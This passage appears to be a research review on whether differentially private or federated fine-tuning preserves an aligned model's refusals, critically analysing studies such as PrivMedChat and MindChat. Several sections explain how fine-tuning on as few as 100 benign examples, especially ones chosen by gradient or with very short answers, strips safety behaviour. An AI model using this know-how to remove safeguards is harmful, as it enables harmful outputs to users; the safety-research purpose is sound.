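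Training all the weights damaged the model's general abilities as well as its safety. Llama 3.1's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model trained on 5,000 examples would be too inaccurate to deploy. With LoRA, the score after 5,000 examples was still 65.3%.

The LoRA columns are therefore the better guide for a federation that trains adapters. After training on 100 examples, the released versions of both models refused slightly more than before, but after 5,000 the ASR was higher than before training in every row. A hospital with thousands of physician letters is closer to the 5,000-example case, though letters may affect refusals differently from Alpaca's general instructions.

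The result also depends on the test. On StrongReject, another set of harmful prompts, the Llama 3.1 model with 10,000 extra refusals avoided a harmful answer 90.5% of the time before fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples and 47.0% afterward. Meta's original model did so 44.8% of the time. The fine-tuned model was therefore about as safe as Meta's original on StrongReject, but its ASR on HEx-PHI was almost ten times that of the original.

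Other groups report much smaller losses. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites an experiment by He and colleagues in which 100 random harmless examples led to an attack success rate of 13%, although 100 examples chosen for their gradients led to more than 70%. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which also uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reports a "comparatively modest" loss from ordinary harmless data.

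### A federated run with no attacker

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) includes a federated baseline without privacy noise. Ten clients each trained LoRA adapters for Llama-2-7B on 500 Alpaca examples. In each of 30 rounds, every client made ten passes over its data, and the server averaged the adapters. A judge model gave the finished model a safety score of 38.5, where higher is safer. When safety examples made up 3% of each client's data, or 15 examples, the score was 95. Helpfulness was almost the same, at 4.23 with the safety examples and 4.24 without them.

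Al Mamun and colleagues give no safety score for the model before training, so the 38.5 isn't a measured loss. They describe the starting point as the pre-trained Llama-2-7B. If this was the base model and not the chat version, it rarely refused requests to begin with. The comparison shows that refusals can survive federated averaging when every client's training data includes some, but it is weak evidence about what happens when clients start from an aligned model and train only on their own notes.

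### Why refusals might be so easy to lose

Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning leaves the model's ability to recognize harmful requests largely intact but disrupts the last step, which turns that recognition into a refusal. They call this step routing.

Their main tool is the Fisher matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's answers are to changes in its weights. For each harmful prompt, they compute the gradient g of the log-probability of a refusal, and they average the products ggᵀ to get a matrix F. If the weights move from their aligned values by a small vector Δ, the model's answers to harmful prompts change by roughly

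½ ΔᵀFΔ.

A move of length a along an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue λ therefore changes the answers by ½λa². With a = 0.1, the change is 0.5 for λ = 100 and 0.005 for λ = 1.

The largest eigenvalues made up 49% of the measured total for refusals and 27% for science questions, so refusals depend on fewer directions. Safety training lowered the largest eigenvalues roughly a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the largest eigenvalue in one part of the final layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science questions.

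Part of this pattern may be a result of lost refusals rather than their cause. For a single output word with probability p, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 − p. If p falls from 0.99 to 0.5, the gradient grows from 0.01 to 0.5 and its square grows 2,500-fold. A matrix built from refusal gradients will therefore tend to shrink when a model learns to refuse and grow when it stops, whatever made it stop. The location of the growth, mainly in the last layers, is more informative than the growth itself.

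They also copied the aligned model's internal state after the final layer into the fine-tuned model as it produced its first word. This restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing. But only a normalisation step and the output matrix come after that state, so copying it would carry over nearly the whole preference even if the damage had started in an earlier layer.

There is stronger evidence that the model still recognises harmful requests. After the 100-example runs, ten safety examples were enough to return the attack success rate to 0%, and learning to recognise harm from scratch would presumably take more.

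A rival explanation is that the gradients for the new task and for safety point in opposing directions, so learning one undoes the other. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) argues this from the measured angles between them. Guo and colleagues tested it by choosing the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. With one ranking method, the original Llama 3.1's ASR was 52.7%, versus 76.2% with random examples. For the version with 10,000 extra refusals, a second ranking method gave 70.6% with low-conflict examples and 63.4% with random ones. Conflict seems to affect how much safety a model loses, but choosing low-conflict examples didn't prevent the collapse.

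*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists further possible explanations for the loss of safety. One is that alignment mainly changes the first few words of an answer. Another is that aligned weights sit in a "safe basin", a region where the model refuses harmful requests, and fine-tuning moves the weights out of it. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

### Limiting the safety loss, or the distance moved

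*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses two kinds of constraint that a developer can use to protect alignment. It defines the safety gap as the model's average loss on the original alignment data minus the lowest loss any model could reach on that data.

The alignment loss constraint mixes safety examples into training and minimises

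task loss + λ · loss on the safety examples,

where λ is now the weight on safety. The remaining safety gap is at most a term that shrinks as 1/λ, plus terms for how far the added safety examples differ from the original ones. The cost to the task is at most λ times the disagreement between the safety answers and the task answers, counted only over prompts that both datasets contain. If the prompts don't overlap, the bound on that cost is zero, provided the model can represent both sets of answers. Clinical notes probably overlap little with harmful requests, which would make safety examples cheap to add.

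The alignment parameter constraint needs no safety data. It keeps the weights within a distance R of their aligned values, and then

safety gap after ≤ safety gap before + L · R,

where L is the steepest rate at which the alignment loss can change within that distance. Chen and colleagues also derive a guaranteed improvement on the task that doesn't depend on R. That can't hold for very small R, since a model that can't move can't improve.

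In their experiments on Llama-2-7B, the parameter constraint kept the alignment loss low but limited learning more than the loss constraint did. The experiments used Orca, a set of general instructions, in place of safety data and did not measure refusals.

In private training, R in the second bound has to cover the random part of the movement as well as the learned part, and the random part can be longer. But the bound assumes movement in the worst possible direction, so a large R doesn't show that the model has stopped refusing.

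### How much depends on the training settings

Better training settings can avoid some of the published safety loss. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and number of gradient accumulation steps. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, better settings cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 15.96% to 4.62% after training on Dolly and from 18.46% to 8.08% after training on Alpaca. Usefulness, scored from 1 to 10, rose from 4.46 to 4.89 on Dolly and fell from 4.98 to 4.67 on Alpaca.

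Those ASRs come from keyword matching, and if Kim and colleagues chose the settings with the same prompts that they report, the improvement is somewhat flattering. They also ran a wider set of tests after training on Dolly:

| Method | ASR, plain harmful requests | ASR, jailbreak prompts | Score on complex harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 15.96% | 57.50% | 80.48 |
| Better settings | 4.62% | 48.85% | 74.76 |
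| LoRA | 3.72% | 44.40% | 73.33 |
| Gradient clipping | 9.62% | 50.00% | 73.33 |
| Averaging the weights during training | 2.50% | 37.25% | 80.00 |

Better settings helped much less against jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request. The comparison doesn't include the model before fine-tuning, so some of that weakness may predate it. The lower scores on harmless prompts may mean that three of the methods kept the model refusing harmful requests partly by making it more cautious in general. On prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, Llama-2's toxicity rate was higher with better settings (6.37%) than with standard fine-tuning (5.66%).

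The gradient clipping here is the ordinary kind, which limits the size of a batch's average gradient rather than each example's gradient, so the 9.62% is not a result about differential privacy.

The dataset made a larger difference than the settings did. When Kim and colleagues trained the same model on 15,000 examples from Orca, the ASR was 0.0%, and with 50,000 it was 0.19%. They found that Orca resembles safety data more than Alpaca and Dolly do, but the similarity score was only 0.013, which they consider too low to explain the result.

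These studies do not establish a single best setting. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), which used examples selected to cause damage, harm rose to a plateau at learning rates above 0.00005 and tended to peak at batch sizes between 10 and 20. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that Qi and colleagues saw slightly less harm with more passes over the data, while another group saw more harm. It also notes that most experiments are run only once, with one group of settings, and that judge models can disagree about the same answer.

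### Comparing private with ordinary training

Private training usually changes these settings. Developers choose larger batches to reduce the noise, often need a different learning rate, and may stop earlier to save privacy budget.

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on 5,000 notes for five passes. With a batch size of 20, the model takes 1,250 steps. With a batch size of 1,000, which is more usual under DP, it takes 25. If the private model keeps more of its refusals, the reason could be the noise, the clipping, the larger batch or the fact that it took 2% as many steps. But training for few steps doesn't guarantee safety. Guo and colleagues' runs, which trained all the weights on 100 examples, also took about 25 steps, at a fairly high learning rate, and most of the refusals disappeared.

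To separate these causes, a study would need to fine-tune the same aligned model at least three times, once with neither clipping nor noise, once with per-example clipping only, and once with both. The batch size, learning rate and number of steps would have to be the same in each run. The study would also need to report how well each model learned the task, because a model may keep its refusals only because it learned nothing.

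Each run would need several repeats. If a model's true ASR is 10%, a test on 330 prompts can easily give anything from 7% to 13% depending on which prompts are chosen, and private training adds more randomness. A difference of two or three points between one private run and one ordinary run would therefore be weak evidence that DP has any effect.

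## Why might clipping and noise protect refusals, and why might they damage them?

Private training may protect refusals by limiting what a model learns from its fine-tuning data, and may damage them by adding random changes to the weights. Almost all the evidence comes from experiments without differential privacy (DP), which fine-tuned models on selected examples, randomly changed a finished model's weights, or added noise to a model's internal signals while it answered. Most of this evidence suggests that a random change does much less damage than a learned change of the same length.

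### Learning less from the data

Fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals through what the model learns, so a model that learns less should keep more of its refusals. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, for 15 passes on one machine. Without noise, the model learned even facts that appeared only once per pass. At ε = 13 and ε = 6, it learned none, including those that appeared 60 times per pass. The experiment had only five facts at each frequency, but the difference was large.

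They also fine-tuned the larger GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, again on one machine, and had it write articles about recent AI topics. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of its claims were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised that to 37.7%, while private fine-tuning resulted in 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8.

Private training doesn't necessarily keep a model closer to its aligned weights, because the noise can be larger than the gradients. It does shrink the part of the weight change that comes from the data, especially for information that only a few records contain. A pattern that every record shares adds up across the batch, so the model still largely learns it.

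This suggests that how well DP protects refusals depends on what erodes them. If a few unusual records are responsible, clipping and noise should block much of the damage. But instruction data may erode refusals because every example answers its prompt, so all the records push the model the same way. Clipping and noise should then block less of the damage. Guo and colleagues' results fit this second explanation better, since fine-tuning all of Llama 3.1's weights on 100 random Alpaca examples removed most of its refusals.

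### Clipping the most damaging examples

There is also evidence that unusual records matter. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, a team scored harmless examples by the squared length of their gradients and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 with the highest scores. These did far more damage than 100 random examples. More than 90% of them had very short answers, and the fine-tuned model tended to answer harmful requests just as briefly. The team then added a term for answer length, so that the score also favoured longer answers. GPT-4 rated harmfulness from 1 to 5. The model scored 1.18 before fine-tuning and these values afterwards:

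| Fine-tuning data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 |
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| 100 chosen by gradient and answer length | 3.47 | 3.71 |
| 100 chosen for resembling harmful examples | 3.52 | 3.40 |

Clipping reduces the influence of examples with long gradients. Suppose 10 of 1,000 examples have gradients of length 20 that weaken refusals, and the other 990 have gradients of length 1 that don't affect them. The ten examples move the average gradient by 0.2 in the harmful direction without clipping, but by only 0.01 with a clipping norm of C = 1.

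The experiments used ordinary training, so the protection from clipping is only inferred, and it may be small. Training on the full datasets, which included the damaging examples, raised the harmfulness score by only 0.20 for Alpaca and 0.43 for Dolly, so clipping couldn't have prevented more harm than that in those runs. Choosing examples for their resemblance to harmful ones did about as much damage as choosing them by gradient, and such examples needn't have long gradients, so clipping may not reduce their effect.

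Clipping also leaves each gradient's direction unchanged. If a hospital trains a model to answer with diagnosis codes, the model sees thousands of very short answers, whose gradients may all point in a similar direction. In the experiments, training on 100 examples with answers of fewer than four tokens (words or parts of words) made Llama-2 much more harmful on the one category of requests that the team tested. Clipping would shorten all such gradients about equally, and a higher learning rate would make up for the shortening.

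### How much random change a model tolerates

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random vectors to the weights of four trained chat models (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna). They scaled the change in each layer to that layer's size and tested 80 harmful requests at each distance from the original weights. The models kept refusing within a region near the original weights, which the paper calls a "safety basin", but refusals collapsed abruptly outside it. Small random changes even stopped some jailbreak prompts from working, although the Llama 2 test had only six such prompts, of which four worked on the unchanged model.

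In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to every weight of Qwen2.5-7B. The model still responded safely to at least 90% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set.

As a rough estimate, once noise dominates a private training run using Adam at a learning rate of 0.0001, 1,000 steps move each trained number randomly by about 0.0001 × √1,000, or 0.003. If the run trains all the weights, that equals the noise that Qwen2.5-7B tolerated. A rank-8 adapter multiplies the noise in one matrix by the small entries of the other, which adds only about 0.0001 to each entry of the full weight matrix. DP-FedLoRA comes closer to the tested level. At rank 32, it has noise of about 0.019 in each adapter entry, and the product of its two noise matrices adds about √32 × 0.019²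 = 0.002 to each entry of the full matrix.

However, these tests spread their noise over the full matrices, while adapter noise affects only inputs that overlap with the adapter's 8 or 32 input directions. Adapter noise therefore disturbs an input along one of those directions much more than the average suggests.

The margin also varies between models and prompts. Chen and colleagues found that a Mistral model lost its safety at much lower noise than Llama 3.1 or Qwen2.5. Peng and colleagues scored safety on a 100-point scale, averaged over many random changes. Removing the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, cut the average from 74 to 21 for an older Mistral model and from 85 to 81 for Llama 2. A hospital that replaces the developer's system prompt could therefore make the model less tolerant of noise.

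### Can noise bring refusals back?

In *Panacea*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on data that was 10% harmful, then added Gaussian noise once to the finished weights. As the noise rose from 0.001 to 0.1, the model gave fewer harmful answers, but its task accuracy also fell, to 0.7% at the highest noise.

A model that can no longer do its task probably can't write usable instructions for a crime either. The harmful score comes from a moderation model that flags harmful content, so gibberish counts as safe, and the score can fall without refusals returning. The full Panacea method keeps the task accuracy by calculating a specific change that makes harmful answers less likely. This calculation requires a set of harmful examples, whereas privacy noise is random and isn't chosen to reduce harmful answers.

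### Noise while the model answers

The most direct evidence that noise damages refusals comes from *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (Shahani and Scheutz, 2025). They added Gaussian noise to the activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers while it computes an answer. In most of the open models they tested, this raised the rate of harmful output by up to 27%, as judged by a separate model, Llama Guard 2.

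For each model, they searched for noise levels that changed the result significantly but left the text readable. The experiment therefore shows that refusals can fail while the text is still readable, but not that a typical amount of noise is dangerous. They found no such level for Qwen2.5, which went straight from coherent refusals to incoherent or empty output.

Shahani and Scheutz also report that step-by-step reasoning held up well under noise. They tested this on a distilled version of DeepSeek R1 that gave harmful answers to 71% of harmful prompts even without noise, so reasoning and refusals weren't compared on the same model. But on 15 competition maths problems, its average fell from 4 correct answers to 0.8 at a noise level of 0.008.

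Noise in activations differs from privacy noise in several ways:

| | Noise in activations | Noise added once to weights | DP-SGD noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it enters | During every answer | After training | At every training step |
| Same error for the same input | No | Yes | Yes, once training ends |
| Later training can correct it | No | No | Partly |

Noise in the weights disturbs activations. If every weight in a matrix has noise of size s, an input vector of length L produces an error of about s × L in each output value. But this error is the same each time the model runs on a given input, whereas Shahani and Scheutz drew new noise for every run.

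Training partly corrects the noise that DP-SGD adds. Clinical notes contain few harmful requests, so this correction would protect refusals only if refusals depend on the same directions in the weights as the skills the model needs for the notes.

Training with noise could in principle also make a model more tolerant of it. Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 from scratch, adding Gaussian noise to its weights each time they computed the loss, and the model forgot less when they fine-tuned it. However, they applied each update to the clean weights, whereas DP noise stays in the weights. When Liu and colleagues trained image classifiers privately, the loss curved more sharply around the final weights, which suggests that private training could instead make a model less tolerant of noise.

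### Where refusals sit in the weights

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* that refusals share directions with other skills. In five Llama and Qwen models, they identified the main directions in which alignment had changed the weights, then kept only the part of a later fine-tuning update along those directions. Keeping this part, rather than the part along random directions, made maths updates more useful and harmful updates more harmful. When they instead removed this part from an update trained on both maths and harmful data, both the maths score and the harm fell. Later gradients may therefore correct some of the noise that affects refusals, but they may also erode refusals while the model learns something useful.

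Other work locates refusals in particular parts of the network. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied selected weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. Each layer of a language model has attention weights, which combine information from different words, and MLP weights, which then process each word separately. Copying the MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention weights. For one Qwen-based model, copying the MLP weights restored 27 out of 30 refusals on AdvBench, while copying the attention weights restored 10. When they copied the MLP weights four layers at a time, layers 8 to 11 always helped most. They also cite a 2024 study by Wei and colleagues that located safety in about 3% of a model's parameters.

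Evenly spread noise would disturb those 3% of weights and the rest equally. If the adapters are only on attention matrices, as in the original example of a 7-billion-parameter model, the noise changes the MLPs' inputs but not their weights. The transplants show which weights can carry refusals into another model, but not which weights noise would have to disturb to break refusals.

Guo and colleagues' Fisher matrix F, which measures how sensitive answers are to changes in the weights, gives a way to compare noise with learning. If every trained number gets small independent noise with standard deviation s, the average change in the model's refusals is about

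½ s² × (sum of F's eigenvalues).

Random noise affects refusals only through the sum, so whether refusals depend on a few directions or many matters only for a learned change, where it makes a large difference. Suppose a model has 4.2 million trained parameters and its most sensitive direction accounts for 10% of the sum. A learned change along that direction then affects refusals about 420,000 times as much as random noise of the same length. Noise would have to be about 650 times as long to have the same effect. This is an inference from the formula, which holds only for small changes and can't predict the sudden collapse at larger ones.

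### Random and learned directions

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the alignment direction as a model's weights after alignment minus its weights before, and reports that moving the weights at right angles to this direction quickly destroys safety. If this also held for random changes, it would suggest that privacy noise damages safety, because nearly all of a random vector is at right angles to any one direction.

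However, the direction that they measured came from fine-tuning on harmful data. The three models tolerated the following movement before they became unsafe:

| Model | Along the alignment direction | Along the harmful direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 |
| Qwen 2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 |

The harmful direction is clearly dangerous, but that can't be because it is at right angles to the alignment direction. Peng and colleagues use a formula that gives a typical cosine of about 0.00001 between two random directions in a 7-billion-parameter model, where 0 means an exact right angle. The random changes in their experiments were therefore also almost exactly at right angles to the alignment direction, and the models tolerated them.

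Random noise also has very little effect along the harmful direction. If the tolerances are fractions of the weight vector's length, as in the method Yang and colleagues followed, noise would have to be about 800 times as long as Llama 2's entire weight vector to typically move the model by 0.0099 in that direction, and far less noise than that would stop the model from working.

Chen and colleagues compared random and learned movement at equal lengths on Qwen2.5-7B:

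- Moving towards an official long-context version of the model affected safety about as little as moving randomly.
- Moving towards a version fine-tuned on Alpaca destroyed safety sooner.
- Moving towards a version fine-tuned on harmful examples destroyed safety very quickly, while other abilities remained.

Clinical notes are probably closer to Alpaca here, since they also differ from the data Qwen's developers used. The comparison is the best evidence that DP could protect refusals on balance, because DP reduces the learned movement and adds random movement, which harms refusals less than learned movement of the same length. But the random movement can be many times longer than the learned movement, so the protection isn't certain.

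They also prove a limit on how much safety any movement can destroy. Suppose that a share p of answers is safe when the weights have Gaussian noise σ. After fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance L, the share under the same noise is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − L/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B, with p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guaranteed share falls to 50% once L reaches about 0.004. The noise itself has a length of about 260 and still leaves 90% of answers safe. The guarantee is so much weaker than the measurement because it has to cover the most damaging direction, and random noise almost never points that way.

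### Flatter word probabilities

DP fine-tuning may also spread a model's probability over more possible next words than ordinary fine-tuning does. Ramesh and colleagues found this in GPT-J, and the effect was larger at smaller ε. GPT-J has no safety training, so the experiment didn't test refusals. But if the same happened to the first word of a refusal, an aligned model might comply more often.

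Suppose a model begins its answer with "I" (as in "I can't help with that") 95% of the time and with "Sure" 5% of the time. One way to flatten these probabilities is to raise the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Raising it from 1 to 1.5 would change them to about 88% and 12%. A model that always picks the most probable word would still refuse every time, because "I" would still be more probable than "Sure". The size of the effect would therefore depend on how the hospital's model picks each word.

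DP doesn't always preserve the ranking of words, though. On articles from GPT-J's original training data, private fine-tuning preserved the ranking and had no significant effect on factual accuracy, but on new material it changed the ranking.

Refusals might survive as well as GPT-J's older knowledge did, since the model also learned them before private training. But ordinary fine-tuning can damage refusals while leaving general knowledge mostly intact, as it did in Guo and colleagues' LoRA run on 5,000 Alpaca examples. Evidence that pre-trained knowledge survives private training is therefore only weak evidence that refusals do too.

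### What DP guarantees for a group of records

DP limits how much one record or client can change the chance of losing refusals, but the limit weakens quickly for groups. Let p be the probability that training produces a model without refusals when k particular records are absent. Now add the records one at a time and apply the definition of DP at each step. With one record, the probability is at most e^ε · p + δ. With two, it is at most e^ε · (e^ε · p + δ) + δ. With k records, it is at most

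e^(kε) · p + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

Under client-level DP, the same formula covers k clients. With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and p = 0.1%, it gives:

| Records or clients (k) | Factor e^(kε) | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% |
| 5 | 148 | 15% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 100% |

The bound rules out almost nothing for a group of ten records, and the attack in *Benign Samples Matter!* used 100. An analysis specific to Gaussian noise can give a tighter limit, but that limit also weakens as the group grows.

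A hospital wants to compare the model before and after training, but DP limits the difference between training with and without one record. Extending the guarantee from one record to the whole dataset roughly gives the hospital's comparison, because training on no records returns the aligned model plus noise. For 5,000 notes at ε = 1, however, the extended guarantee allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of e^5,000, so it puts no useful limit on how much safety the model can lose.

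Client-level DP in a very small federation is an exception. With five hospitals and ε = 1, the factor for all five together is 148. If noise alone had a 0.01% chance of destroying the refusals, training on all five hospitals' data could raise that chance to at most about 1.6%. But the same bound would stop the model from learning much from the hospitals, and the noise it requires might be large enough to destroy the refusals by itself.

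## What has been measured on refusals and harmful answers after private training?

No published study seems to have tested whether an aligned model still refuses harmful requests after differentially private fine-tuning, whether federated or on one machine. Six differently worded searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study that ran a refusal or jailbreak benchmark before and after such training. The searches didn't cover PubMed, news sites or the wider web, so a hospital or company may have published a test elsewhere.

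Several studies could have measured refusals and harmful answers after private training, but they tested other properties. *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (2025) added noise to the federated training of Llama models in one experiment and compared Llama-3.1-8B with an aligned version of it in another. Both experiments measured how much training text the models leaked, and the aligned version leaked less. Du and colleagues tested their private models for usefulness and privacy leakage, Xu and colleagues for general knowledge and reasoning, and Sarwar and Dipta for toxicity. *Vision Paper* (2026), which argues for decentralised alignment, conjectures that DP noise "may disproportionately degrade alignment quality".

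### PrivMedChat

Bhujel (2026), in *PrivMedChat*, comes closest, with a count of harmful answers from a medical chatbot after private training. The training was not federated. It started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an aligned chat model, and used DP-SGD on LoRA adapters in three stages:

1. Supervised training on 174,957 examples from conversations between patients and doctors.
2. Training a reward model on 27,410 pairs of replies. The preferred reply came from a doctor, and the rejected one from a language model told to answer as a non-expert.
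3. Reinforcement learning with that reward model.

Bhujel tested models that stopped after the first stage ("private supervised") and models that went through all three ("full private pipeline"), each at ε = 1, 3, 5 and 7. Every model answered 500 patient questions that were not in the training data, and automatic rules flagged harmful advice and hallucinations, meaning made-up content:

| Model | ε | Harmful advice | Hallucination |
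|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Ordinary supervised | – | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | – | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Private supervised | 1 | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Private supervised | 3 | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Private supervised | 5 | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| Private supervised | 7 | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| Full private pipeline | 1 | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Full private pipeline | 3 | 0.8% | 3.0% |
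| Full private pipeline | 5 | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| Full private pipeline | 7 | 0.4% | 1.4% |

Averaged over the four values of ε, the rate of harmful advice was 0.25% for private supervised training (5 of 2,000 answers) and 0.50% for the full pipeline (10 of 2,000). These figures don't support Bhujel's conclusion that the full pipeline is safer than both ordinary training and private supervised training. The difference isn't good evidence that the full pipeline is more dangerous, either. If the true rates were equal and the answers independent, a split at least this uneven would happen about 30% of the time, and Bhujel notes that the confidence intervals overlap. The full pipeline did better than ordinary reinforcement learning, which gave 6 harmful answers out of 500, but these counts are also small.

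The average hallucination rate was 1.9% for the full pipeline and 2.3% for private supervised training, a difference of eight answers out of 2,000. The starting model, ordinary reinforcement learning and private supervised training at ε = 1 all had lower rates than any version of the full pipeline, although Bhujel describes the pipeline's rates as the lowest overall. The rules are a cruder test than checking whether each claim is true, which Ramesh and colleagues did with GPT-J.

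The best support for the safety claim comes from three language models that rated answers to 400 questions. The average safety score was 3.10 for the full pipeline at ε = 7, 2.57 for private supervised training and 2.53 for non-private supervised training. The large gap is between models with and without preference training, but the raters didn't score non-private reinforcement learning, so the results can't show whether doing the preference training privately made it better or worse. The two supervised models scored nearly the same, so clipping and noise seem to have made little difference to how safe the answers looked on ordinary medical questions.

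The two kinds of private model also don't have equal privacy. According to the text, the ε values of the stages add up to the total, but the accounting table gives every stage the full amount. A pipeline labelled ε = 7 therefore has three stages at ε = 7 each, or 21 by simple addition. A tighter accounting method would give less than 21, but still more than the supervised model's 7.

The 500 prompts were all patients' questions, and none was a request that a safe model should refuse. The harmful-advice rate therefore measures how often an ordinary question received a dangerous answer. A model could have a rate of 0.2% on this test and still explain how to poison someone when asked. Bhujel lists improving refusals under DP noise as future work.

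The preference data probably didn't teach the model to refuse either. The preferred replies were doctors' answers to questions, and a filter removed rejected replies with phrases such as "I am an AI". The aim was to make the reward model favour specific, expert answers over generic or hedged ones. That may be right for patients' questions, but rewarding a model for hedging less could also make it less cautious about harmful requests, though the experiment didn't test this inference.

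One printed example shows that private training made the model's replies sound like the doctors'. A user asks about the prognosis of a father who is on a ventilator after a cardiac arrest. The starting model's reply describes the prognosis as uncertain and offers general information. The private model's reply, like the real doctor's, states that the prognosis is poor and that he may not survive, but it also describes him as breathing "on his own with the help of a machine".

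### Did the private models learn less?

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The starting model had a perplexity of 37.3 on the doctors' actual replies. Private supervised training lowered this to about 25, and ordinary supervised training lowered it to 20.0. By this measure, private training produced most of the improvement that ordinary training did.

But the private supervised models learned almost nothing on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions with the answers yes, no and maybe. The starting model answered yes to nearly everything and scored 55.4%. Ordinary supervised training raised the score to 64.2%, while the private supervised models scored between 53.4% and 55.4% and still mostly answered yes. Bhujel calls this bias toward yes a side effect of DP noise. However, the bias was even stronger in the starting model, so a simpler explanation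 is that ordinary training partly removed it and private training left more of it in place.

Refusals could survive private training for the same reason, but another method that learned equally little might keep them just as well.

*PrivMedChat* also shows that an aligned chat model can remain fluent after heavy noise. The supervised stage trained about 13.6 million parameters, and the accounting table implies batches of four examples. Calculated from these settings, the noise in each step at ε = 1 would have a length of about 520, while the average gradient has a length of at most 1. The list of settings instead gives batches of 16 to 64, which would reduce the noise length to between 130 and 33. The result agrees with the earlier estimates that models tolerate long random changes, but a model can stay fluent and still lose its refusals.

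### Safety as confidentiality

Xue, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Mental Health Support with Large Language Models*, used federated training to turn Qwen3-8B, an open chat model, into a counselling chatbot called MindChat. Ten clients trained for 100 rounds on about 5,700 synthetic counselling sessions, divided among them by theme. Before sending an adapter update, each client clipped it to a length of 1 and added Gaussian noise, for a stated client-level guarantee of ε = 1.

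The results include a safety score from 0 to 1, which measures how well a chatbot protects the user's privacy. An automatic judge gave all nine chatbots in the comparison 1.00. Four postgraduates with training in psychology gave Qwen3-8B 0.80 and MindChat 0.93. This difference isn't good evidence that private federated training made harmful answers less likely, because a chatbot that explained methods of self-harm without asking for personal details could presumably get full marks.

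The evaluation doesn't include harmful requests. A smaller experiment with two clients compares training with and without DP, but only on memorisation and privacy attacks.

MindChat also probably didn't receive the noise its paper describes. The formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 4.8 in every entry of a client's adapter update. Averaging the updates of ten equal-sized clients would reduce that to about 1.5. After one round, the product of the two noisy rank-16 matrices would change each entry of the full weight matrix by about √16 × 1.5², or 9. A change that large should make any model of this kind produce gibberish. Qwen2.5-7B kept its refusals with noise of 0.003 per weight, about 1/3,000 as much.

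MindChat instead scored higher than Qwen3-8B on counselling. In the two-client experiment, the main membership inference attack also did almost as well at ε = 1 (0.72) as without DP (0.74), on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both results would be easier to explain if the model had received much less noise than the formula gives. This is an inference from the published settings, but it makes MindChat's good scores weak evidence that models tolerate strong client-level privacy.

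### Privacy preferences without DP

Some studies train models to withhold private information without using differential privacy. This training can affect safety differently from clipping and noise. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (Yang, Liu and Li, 2026) uses a method called P3M, which adds pairs of answers to the preference data. In each pair, the preferred answer withholds a made-up private identifier and the rejected answer reveals it. The amount of helpfulness and harmlessness data stays the same.

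They measured harmlessness as the share of 150 test pairs in which the model gave the more harmless answer a higher probability per word:

| Privacy pairs, relative to the basic set | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 44.4% |
| Half | 44.1% | 43.1% |
| All | 43.6% | 43.1% |
| All, twice | 42.7% | 48.9% |

In the 270-million-parameter model, harmlessness fell by the equivalent of about five test pairs as the number of privacy pairs rose. In the 2-billion-parameter model, it dipped slightly and then rose, but the last figure had a standard deviation of 7.3 points over three runs.

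All eight scores are below 50%, so the models usually gave the more harmful answer a higher probability, even without any privacy pairs. When a safety-trained model scores below chance on a test, the score is probably weak evidence of whether the model would refuse a dangerous request.

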